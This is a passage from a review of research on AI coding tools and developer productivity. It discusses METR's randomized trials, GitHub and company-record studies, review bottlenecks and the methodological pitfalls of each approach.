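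The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference was not significant, with an interval from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost. The researchers also found no significant difference in an automated score of code quality. This is mildly reassuring, but they had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

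The time measurements were also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many later estimated their own hours. Of the 225 people due to take part in the second phase, only a third submitted a working solution. Many never started, but if some gave up because the code was bad, the results would miss the problem the researchers were looking for.

The same study is a common source for the claim that AI saves 30.7% of developers' time. That figure comes from the first phase, in which Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who already used and liked it instead of assigning it at random, partly so that nobody would break the rules. The AI group had more Java beginners, which could make the saving look too small, but people who like AI tools may also benefit most from them, which would make it look too large. The random assignment in the second phase applies only to the maintenance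 result.

### Trials of current agents

These workplace trials tested tools much weaker than the agents most developers now use. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professional developers to work with or without 2026 coding agents and compared their ordinary work. Scaling the old 26% figure to account for better models would be guesswork, because agents take over different parts of the job and a pull request may no longer represent the same amount of work.

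A large trial with set tasks may soon provide more evidence. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment in August 2026 with 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company. They assigned 849 people to work without AI, 2,977 to use Copilot with a smaller Claude model, and 2,980 to use it with stronger models as well. Each person gets seven hours for 14 programming tasks, and hidden tests score the code. The registration doesn't include results.

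The researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt when given the written assignment, so the trial leaves out some of the work on which AI saves the most time. They also included 2,556 employees in jobs such as sales, who generally can't code. All of them get AI, and the plan sets their score without it to zero. An average that includes them would partly reflect this assumption, so it is safer to compare only the 4,250 developers and technical experts.

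Smaller trials provide tentative evidence. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Students with an agent were faster and more accurate than those with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. But they understood their own code less well, and did little better than the chatbot group when they had to extend it without the agent. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Both groups had some AI, so the trial doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it.

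Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a longer trial, on research instead of software, in which the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists free access to Claude Code for two months. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Papers may take longer than that to produce, or the extra projects may have been less worth finishing. The offer also changed behavior only modestly. For example, 34% of the group used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group.

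Future trials with developers will probably also produce small differences in use. In JetBrains' survey, 90% of developers already used agents every week, so offering one to a typical group could raise weekly use by 10 percentage points at most. The effect of the offer would be a fifth as large as in a trial where use rises by 50 points, and detecting it would take 25 times as many people. Researchers could instead take agents away from the control group, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refuse to join a study that requires them to work without AI. Comparing a stronger agent with a weaker one would be easier to arrange, but it would measure only the gain from upgrading.

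## Randomizing task by task with experienced developers

Researchers can also randomize individual tasks instead of people. Each developer lists real tasks they intend to do, and researchers randomly assign each task to allow or forbid AI. They can then compare the same developer's work under both conditions.

Suppose one developer takes an hour over a typical task, another takes three hours, and AI makes no difference to either. If only the faster developer is randomly assigned to use AI, it will appear to cut the time by two thirds. If both use AI for a random half of their tasks, the AI and non-AI groups each include work by both developers, and a difference can arise only from which tasks happen to land in each group. Randomizing by task can therefore produce useful results with a few dozen developers, while randomizing by developer might require thousands.

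Developers list their tasks before randomization, so they can't raise their measured output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they can when a trial counts pull requests. But because the list is fixed, the trial leaves out anything developers gain by switching to different tasks once they have AI.

The design depends heavily on the developers' cooperation. They know that any task they list may be assigned to be done without AI, so they may leave some tasks off the list. After the assignment, they may abandon a task or save the ones without AI for when they feel fresh. What they learn about the code while using AI may also speed up their next task without it. Most importantly, they have to be willing to do about half of the listed tasks without AI.

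### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and had about 1.1 million lines of code, and most projects had strict standards for new contributions.

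The developers listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway, and broke larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they were allowed any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. If they couldn't, they still had search engines but no generative AI, including autocomplete. They sent each finished change for review as normal, reported how long they had worked on it before and after the review, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

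METR gave most of them a subscription to Cursor, the AI code editor, and a short training session. They mainly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the tasks.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% *longer* with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84, so the developers worked at about 84% of their normal speed.

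The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, this means they expected to take 76 minutes with AI and later thought they had taken 80, when they had really taken 119. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. When METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, the economists predicted an average saving of 39% and the machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

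The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They could also tell to some extent where AI would help, though they were wrong about its overall effect. On tasks where they had forecast that AI would save at least a third of the time, it didn't slow them down.

### How METR estimated the effect

The simplest estimate would divide the average time with AI by the average time without it. That gives an increase of 34%, much more than 19%. But the coin flips happened to give AI slightly harder tasks, which the developers had expected to take 116 minutes by hand on average, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

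log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. Logarithms make the comparison proportional, so a 20-minute task that takes 24 minutes counts the same as a 100-minute task that takes 120. The percentage change in time is *e*^*b* − 1, so a *b* of about 0.174 gives the 19%. Correcting for the forecasts is fair because the developers made them before the draw, so its result couldn't have affected them.

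The forecasts also reduce the noise, but a lot remains. The width of the interval implies that tasks often took almost twice as long as the regression would predict, or only about half as long. Halving the interval's width would require about four times as many tasks, or nearly a thousand.

Other ways of calculating the slowdown gave similar results. METR had to estimate the time spent after review for 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. Even with extreme assumptions in either direction, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. Developers' time reports could also have been biased, but on the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the reports and 25% based on the recordings.

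### Why AI might have slowed them down

A slowdown is odd in this design because developers could always ignore the AI. If they had known it was slowing them down, they should have done no worse than without it. Their optimism probably explains much of the slowdown, since developers who believed the AI saved a fifth of their time had little reason to stop using it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including this optimism. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add. It slowed them down more on familiar types of task than on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. The size and complexity of the projects also made mistakes more likely. Developers complained that AI edited unrelated parts of the code and lacked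 unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

The remaining explanation is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and often spent time checking and testing ones they then rejected. On the recorded tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They also spent a larger share of their time idle. They spent a smaller share writing code and looking for information, which may be why the work felt faster.

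METR had too little data to test these explanations properly. For example, it collected familiarity ratings for only the later half of the tasks, and comparisons among subgroups of 246 tasks are very noisy. Its evidence against explanations that would have undermined the main result is more useful. METR checked 54 recordings of tasks done without AI and found AI use in 3, so few people broke the rules. Developers failed to complete 7 assigned tasks without AI and 6 with it, but those who completed everything still slowed down by 21%. Developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task slowed down by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result.

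One participant, who had maintained a program that imitates a web browser since 2012, later published an account of 19 tasks, nine of them done with AI. The program had just over a million lines of code. Some of the AI tasks took much longer than forecast. Writing a large set of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. The agent didn't follow the project's style despite many examples in neighboring folders, so the participant had to check each batch and revise the prompt. In another task, Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that doesn't exist in the web standard the participant was implementing, then produced long justifications for it.

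Yet the participant found repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. The participant concluded that AI had slowed the work down while making it feel faster. On tasks without AI, the participant simply sat down and wrote code, and the screen recording helped prevent distraction. One person's experience can't settle whether AI slowed the work, because some tasks without AI also missed their forecasts and nobody knows how long the tests would have taken to write by hand.

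### The main objections

METR studied only sixteen developers and did not choose them at random from all developers. The standard interval mostly describes the uncertainty about these people's tasks. When Becker and colleagues allowed for the possibility of having drawn different developers, one method gave a somewhat wider interval. The standard interval already starts at 2%, so a wider one could easily include zero. But about three quarters of the developers slowed down, so the result does not depend on one or two people.

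Many critics blamed the slowdown on a lack of practice. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. METR replied that developers with previous Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that people didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours with it. The participant who published an account was new to agents but also doubted that inexperience mattered much, because the agent was easy to learn.

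This reply doesn't cover people with hundreds of hours of practice. In the original analysis, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI, and many readers took this as a sign that skill makes the difference. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had more than 100 hours of experience before the study. AI had slowed that developer down, and including them brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

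METR largely accepted the objection that the projects were unusual. Becker and colleagues listed claims that their results don't support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers and that it wouldn't soon help the developers in the study. They thought AI could still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and the trials with set tasks described earlier found time savings there. The 19% figure applies to experts working on code they knew with early-2025 tools, so it can't support a claim about coding tools in general.

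The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is harder to dismiss. They were experienced and were judging tasks they had just done, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. That is a strong reason not to treat reported gains from AI as measurements, though some of those reports may be correct.

### The repeat that began in August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wider use. It covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 new ones came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The method was the same, but METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

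| | Early 2025 | Repeat, returning developers | Repeat, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Speed relative to no AI | 0.84 times | 1.22 times | 1.04 times |

METR's February results (METR, 2026) thus lean toward a speedup, although both intervals for the repeat study include zero. The evidence for a change since early 2025 is somewhat stronger. The shift from +19% to −18% is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone if the ten returning developers were typical of the original sixteen. The difference between returning and new developers could easily be due to chance.

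People have misread these figures in opposite ways. Some online posts presented them as proof of an 18% productivity gain, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, rightly objected. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding research, instead describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", when it had moved from a slowdown to an apparent speedup. METR's wording may partly explain the confusion, since "a speedup of -18%" sounds like a slowdown, but the minus sign means that the tasks took less time.

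### Why METR calls the result a weak signal

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The evidence is weak mainly because more and more developers refused to work without AI, even though METR was paying them to do tasks they chose. One person from the first trial wanted to help but said they liked AI too much to work without it. Developers who refuse probably expect the most from AI, so the trial loses many of the people AI might help most.

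Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but take them twenty, because being randomly assigned to do one without AI would be so painful.

This can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and three take two hours each. All ten take 100 hours by hand and 7 × 9 + 3 × 2 = 69 hours with AI, so the true saving is 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial includes only the other seven, which take 70 hours by hand and 63 with AI, so the measured saving is 10%. Randomization doesn't correct this because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial.

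In general, if *w* is the share of by-hand hours that developers withhold,

true saving = (1 − *w*) × saving on submitted tasks + *w* × saving on withheld tasks.

In the example, this is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. If the new developers in METR's repeat had withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time for that part, their 4% saving would become about 13%. Nobody can calculate the actual correction, because the trial has no data on the withheld tasks. METR believes selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

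Developers in the first trial guessed the overall gain from AI poorly, but they were better at picking out the tasks where it helped, so the withheld tasks may have been ones where AI would have helped more than usual. The public data from the repeat also suggest this. An outside analyst estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest, though the analyst chose that cutoff partly because it gave a bigger difference.

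Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse, since developers got less compensation for an unpleasant way of working. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the increase in refusals may come from the pay cut, although METR attributes most of it to higher expectations of AI.

After the draw, some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slow ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report their hours, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slow, as in the earlier example with three agents. Some also said that the finished work differed in quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.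 Measuring only time misses these differences.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect, which is likely but not certain. Developers who have relied on agents for months may be out of practice at coding by hand. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If their skills have faded, tasks without AI take them longer than they once did, and part of any measured saving only makes up for that lost speed. Some of the withheld tasks may also be Cadillac tasks, and including those would raise the measured saving by more than it would raise the value of the work.

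METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but calls the method "now unreliable". The repeat study makes it hard to keep citing the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools, but it doesn't provide a replacement figure.

### Options for a new design

METR plans to keep studying the question with surveys, session logs and other records, but it also lists several ways to run better trials. One is to make them shorter and more intense, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up agents for two months might do so for a weekend. Researchers could also monitor more closely whether people finish every task. These changes would probably reduce refusals and withheld tasks, but a weekend is too short for large projects and slow reviews. The trials would also be expensive, since 800 tasks at two hours each, the average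 in the first trial, cost about $80,000 in pay at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150.

Researchers could also give everyone the same set task, so that developers could not withhold the work that suits AI best. But this would lose the realism that made the original trial valuable, because few people have years of experience with the code in a set task, and that familiarity seems to have affected how much AI helped.

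Randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for all of their work or none of it, would also stop developers from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, and researchers wouldn't have to time overlapping tasks. But the group without AI would have to give it up completely, so METR expects even more refusals, and the trial would need many more participants. For ordinary work with current agents, this design may be practical only where an employer controls access to the tools, and even there people can leave or use AI in secret.

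None of these changes fully solves the problem of refusal as long as one side has to work without AI. METR doesn't appear to have repeated the task-by-task trial since. Its latest experiment avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each participant had eight hours of active work.

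Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. Counting only active human time excludes the hours when an agent works alone. The script's running time provides a score at every point in the task, so researchers can compare participants even if they never finish. Few ordinary software tasks have such a convenient score, and the 1.8-fold figure covers only the upgrade from one model to the other on a single research task.

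## Estimating effects from company and repository records

Companies and sites such as GitHub hold years of records from before and after developers began using AI. With these records, researchers can study thousands of people at once without asking anyone to give up their tools, a request that undermined METR's repeat trial. But the developers chose when to adopt AI, so researchers have to estimate what those developers would have done without it.

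### Comparing changes instead of levels

In the earlier example of a firm with a useless tool, the fifty keen developers who adopt it merge ten pull requests a month and the other fifty merge six. *Difference-in-differences* compares how much each group changes over time, which removes the gap that existed from the start. Suppose the firm also buys faster test servers, and everyone merges one more pull request a month. The estimated effect of the tool is

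(11 − 10) − (7 − 6) = 0,

which is correct. If the tool really added two pull requests, the adopters would reach 13 and the estimate would be 2.

This works only if, without the tool, adopters' output would have changed as much as everyone else's, an assumption economists call *parallel trends*. Whether it holds can depend on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. The keen developers' output rose by 10% and the others' by 17%, so a researcher who expected equal percentage changes would conclude that the useless tool cut output by about 6%.

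An *event study* aligns developers by their own adoption dates and estimates a separate effect for each week or month before and after. If adopters' output was already growing faster than the comparison group's before they had the tool, the trends weren't parallel. Estimates near zero before adoption make parallel trends more plausible, but they can't rule out another change that begins in the same week as adoption. Developers may well install an agent because a big project has just started, in which case their output would jump whether or not the agent helped.

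*Placebo tests* help show how much other factors distort estimates of AI's effect. Researchers repeat the analysis where AI can't have had an effect, for example with a made-up adoption date or a tool that has no AI in it. If they still find a gain, it comes from something else.

Estimates can also be wrong when developers adopt AI at different times. Suppose one developer adopts an agent in January and completes one extra pull request that month, two extra in February, and so on. Another adopts in July and completes one extra that month. A simple regression may use the first developer as a comparison for the second and find no effect, because both developers' output rose by one pull request from June to July. Newer methods compare adopters only with developers who haven't adopted yet, but few remain once nearly everyone uses AI.

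### More than 100,000 GitHub developers

Demirer and colleagues ran matched event studies on more than 100,000 developers. They dated each developer's adoption using Microsoft's Copilot records and traces in public repositories, such as a Claude Code configuration file or a pull request opened by Codex. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier.

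Requiring a pull request means that both the adopter and the comparison developer were active at the start. Taking the comparison developers from a year earlier avoids comparing adopters with people who secretly use AI too. But anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years is counted as part of the tool's effect.

The table gives the average changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
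|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | 1.3 times |

People usually quote the cumulative gains in commits: roughly 40% with autocomplete, 140% after adding the first kind of agent, and 180% after adding the second. These figures add up separate effects (36 + 109 + 34 = 179) estimated on different developers in different years, so no single group was measured going from no AI to a 180% gain. The same sum for releases is only 30%.

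The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who started with little. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, gained 217% with agents working alongside them. The most active quarter gained 62%, which is probably a better guide to the effect on full-time professionals.

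As placebo tests, Demirer and colleagues studied people who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, and people who began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Commits jumped just after both events, then quickly fell back. The long-run estimates were 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers interpret as no effect, and 23% for Docker, which may make developers more productive. Busy periods could account for a good part of the 36% estimate for autocomplete, but the 109% for agents is far too large to explain this way. Cui and colleagues' trials of the same autocomplete tool are only a loose check on the 36%, because they found a larger gain in pull requests (26%) than in commits (14%), while Demirer and colleagues found the reverse.

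The small effect on releases is also less certain than it looks. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the analysis excludes developers who had no releases in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, this reduces the sample from about 17,300 developers to 2,800. Part of the gap between the effects on commits and releases may therefore reflect a difference between developers who regularly publish software and everyone else.

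The researchers also looked at whether gains grow because developers learn to use agents or because the agents improve. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect fell and leveled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among early autocomplete users, whose tool kept the same model throughout. This suggests that better models contribute more to the growth in gains than practice does.

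### More apps, but no more use

A release doesn't show that anyone wanted the software, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores and measured how much people used each one in its first three months. They left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled.

Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000 a month. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, although that increase began before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no clear increase.

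Total use of each month's new apps did not rise in any store. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may resemble the Cadillac tasks described earlier, which people took on only because AI reduced the effort required. But people have limited time for new apps, so good ones could also be going unnoticed. The counts have no comparison group, and they exclude the internal software that many professional developers write.

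### A model with six layers

To explain why gains shrink on the way to a release, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. At each layer after the first, a CES function combines output from the layer below with further effort, such as review. If AI makes the output from below *A* times as plentiful and effort stays the same, the layer's own output rises by a factor of

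gain = (θ × A^r + 1 − θ)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the output from below and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, so *r* is about −3.

Take a single layer where code and review have equal weight, so θ is 0.5. If code becomes 2.8 times as plentiful, the gain is

(0.5 × 2.8^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24 times.

With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the gain is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26 times. Almost all of that gain is reached with 2.8 times as much code, so adding more code would help very little unless review also expands.

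The fitted model gives the output from below more weight, with θ at 0.75, but the gain has to pass through five layers. The researchers chose both values to match the results for autocomplete, because it directly affects only the first layer. Starting from the 228% increase in lines of code, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
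| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. For agents that work alongside a developer, the same values predict only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. Agents may also help directly with the later steps, which could explain the difference.

The model fits well, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five points. The low elasticity also depends heavily on lines of code, probably the least reliable measure in the chain. The evidence for strong complements comes from the steep fall from 228% to 51% at the first step. If the calculation starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 fits the remaining four points about as well. The researchers call the model highly stylized and the exercise suggestive.

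The model also assumes that developers don't shift time between tasks. A developer who saves two hours of coding can spend them on review, which would increase the overall gain. The 1.26 limit therefore applies only to a team whose reviewing time is fixed.

### Adoption across 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on about 300 million work events at 718 private companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They cover code, calendars, AI use and Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks and mark them as done.

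Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Before buying an AI tool, a company usually gathers information, runs a pilot and gets approval from its lawyers and security staff. How long this takes probably has little to do with how fast the firm's output is growing. It also has little to do with whether one engineer is having a busy week, so this design avoids much of the problem with individual adoption dates. A firm might still buy agents just as it begins a large expansion.

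After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects (12%, 9% and 5%, respectively), and only their effect on commits was statistically significant.

Finished work rose much less, if at all. Chen and Stratton counted completed Jira issues, which teams close once the code is running for customers, and completed *epics*, which are whole features or projects. Both increased slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12%. A 10% gain would fit the data and be valuable, but it would be less than half the gain in pull requests.

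Teams may have taken on bigger tasks, so that each completed issue represented more work. To test this, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggested that engineers may have used the saved time for testing, more thorough reviews or cleaning up old code. Some of that work would be valuable without increasing the number of issues closed.

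Code review seems to have become a bottleneck. After firms got coding agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. More code alone could lengthen the review queue, but the additional revisions suggest the code also needed more work.

Employment hardly changed. For agents, Chen and Stratton rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a large cut could still have happened. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, found that growth in the number of US coders had slowed sharply since ChatGPT appeared. The two results are compatible. If all firms hired fewer engineers because they expected AI to improve, difference-in-differences would not detect the change, because it compares adopters with non-adopters.

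### Why the two studies differ so much

Both studies find that much of the gain in code never reaches finished software, but their estimates of that gain differ widely. For the GitHub study, the comparison below uses the results for agents working alongside a developer.

| | GitHub developers | 718 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public repositories, plus Microsoft's usage records | Private company records |
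| Adoption | A developer's first observed use | A firm's adoption |
| Compared with | Similar developers a year earlier | Firms that adopted later or not at all |
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +109% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Finished work | Releases +20% | No significant rise; more than 12% ruled out |

Much of the gap comes from what counts as adoption. A firm's average includes engineers who never open the agent, just as a trial that measures the effect of offering a tool includes people who never use it. The GitHub study includes only people who chose to use an agent, and they probably expected to benefit.

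Low starting points and busy periods also push the GitHub figures up. A typical adopter of Claude Code in that study had made three commits a week in public repositories, so one evening project could double that number. For a company that wants to know how agents will affect its whole staff, Chen and Stratton deserves more weight. The GitHub study is more useful for comparing generations of tools, because it applies nearly the same method to each.

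### Results for particular tools and companies

Smaller studies mostly find gains in pull requests between these two. Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago, studied companies that made Cursor's agent their default. According to LeadDev, these companies merged 39% more pull requests, and their rates of fixes and undone changes did not get worse. The study compares 24 organizations with only eight others, so unusual growth or a hiring freeze at one or two of the eight could noticeably shift the result.

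*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues, found less encouraging results when it compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. Commits and lines of code rose at first, but the gain shrank in the second month and was gone by the third, while the code remained more complex. Complex code is harder to change, so the projects may have gained some of their early speed by making later work harder.

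Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found no such fading at Microsoft, where they work. They studied engineers who were using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in the second week of January 2026. They estimated what these engineers would have produced without the tools by building a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of output from engineers who never used either one. They chose the weights so that the mix closely matched the adopters' output before that week.

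Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the synthetic control over almost four months (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). A placebo test with a made-up adoption date in October 2025 gave an estimated effect of −1.1%, with zero well inside its interval. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding the new agents to older AI tools.

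Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain why the gain lasted. They also note that Microsoft's figures follow the same people over time, whereas a project's average can fall when less enthusiastic developers start using the tool. They didn't measure code complexity, so they can't tell whether it was also building up in the engineers' code.

The same researchers compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. This doesn't show that using agents more often would produce those gains. Engineers have more to merge and more reasons to open an agent in a week full of coding than in a week of planning meetings.

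At the company that set out to double merged pull requests, the estimated effect of AI depended heavily on the method. He et al. first compared developers before and after they adopted AI, with one adjustment for the period after the company announced its target, and estimated a gain of 42%. Adjusting for every calendar month reduced the estimate to 22%. Two newer methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI gave estimates of 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

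These figures treat adoption as a single step, although the gain seemed to grow with use. Allowing for that, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output per developer about 1.5-fold by April 2026, while actual output had risen 2.1-fold. The rest of the increase occurred in the same months for all developers, so the data can't show whether better AI or something else caused it. Developers who used AI most had gained about threefold, but they may have used it so much because they had more code to write.

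They also found that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases, which conflicts with the idea that better models matter more than practice. However, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

### Whether review will remain the bottleneck

At the same company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. Output still kept rising because the company relied less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Late in the study, the company began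 letting AI approve some changes automatically.

A company can clear the review queue if it is willing to let AI do the reviewing. In the equal-weights example, if a company produces 2.8 times as much code with no more review, output rises to 1.24 times its original level. If AI also doubles the amount of effective review, output rises to 2.27 times that level. Demirer and colleagues see the bottleneck moving along the chain as tools take on later steps. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that they and other researchers expect better AI to ease today's bottlenecks.

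If AI reviewers are as effective as people at catching faults, the company has removed a real constraint, but if they miss more, it has shifted work to whoever deals with those faults later. The rate at which changes were undone stayed flat at this company, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But He and colleagues had no data on failures in running systems, and problems such as code that nobody understands can take years to appear.

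*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged slightly faster on average than people's, so slow review of agents' work still isn't universal. The difference was significant only for Copilot and Codex, and many of the agents' pull requests were simple jobs such as updating documentation. Agents' pull requests also tended to attract more comments, so faster merging didn't necessarily mean less work for reviewers.

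The shortage of human reviewers will probably ease, especially for routine changes that automatic tests can check well. Even then, finished work may not keep pace with the amount of code, because teams still have to decide what to build and find out whether customers want it. Judging by the app stores, users' attention already seems scarce. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they could track both the features completed and the faults customers report at firms that hand review to AI.

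## Using developers' own estimates and session logs

Researchers can ask developers what they would have done without AI, rather than infer it from other people's output. They can also have a language model read the log of a session with an agent and estimate how long a person would have needed. Both methods rely on an opinion about what would have happened, with no comparison group to check it against.

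### How the wording changes the answer

Asked how much more productive AI makes them, some people will think of time and others of output or value, so their answers may refer to any of the three uplift measures. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR tried to separate speed from value. It asked respondents how much faster AI made their tasks, then asked about value in three ways:

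- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

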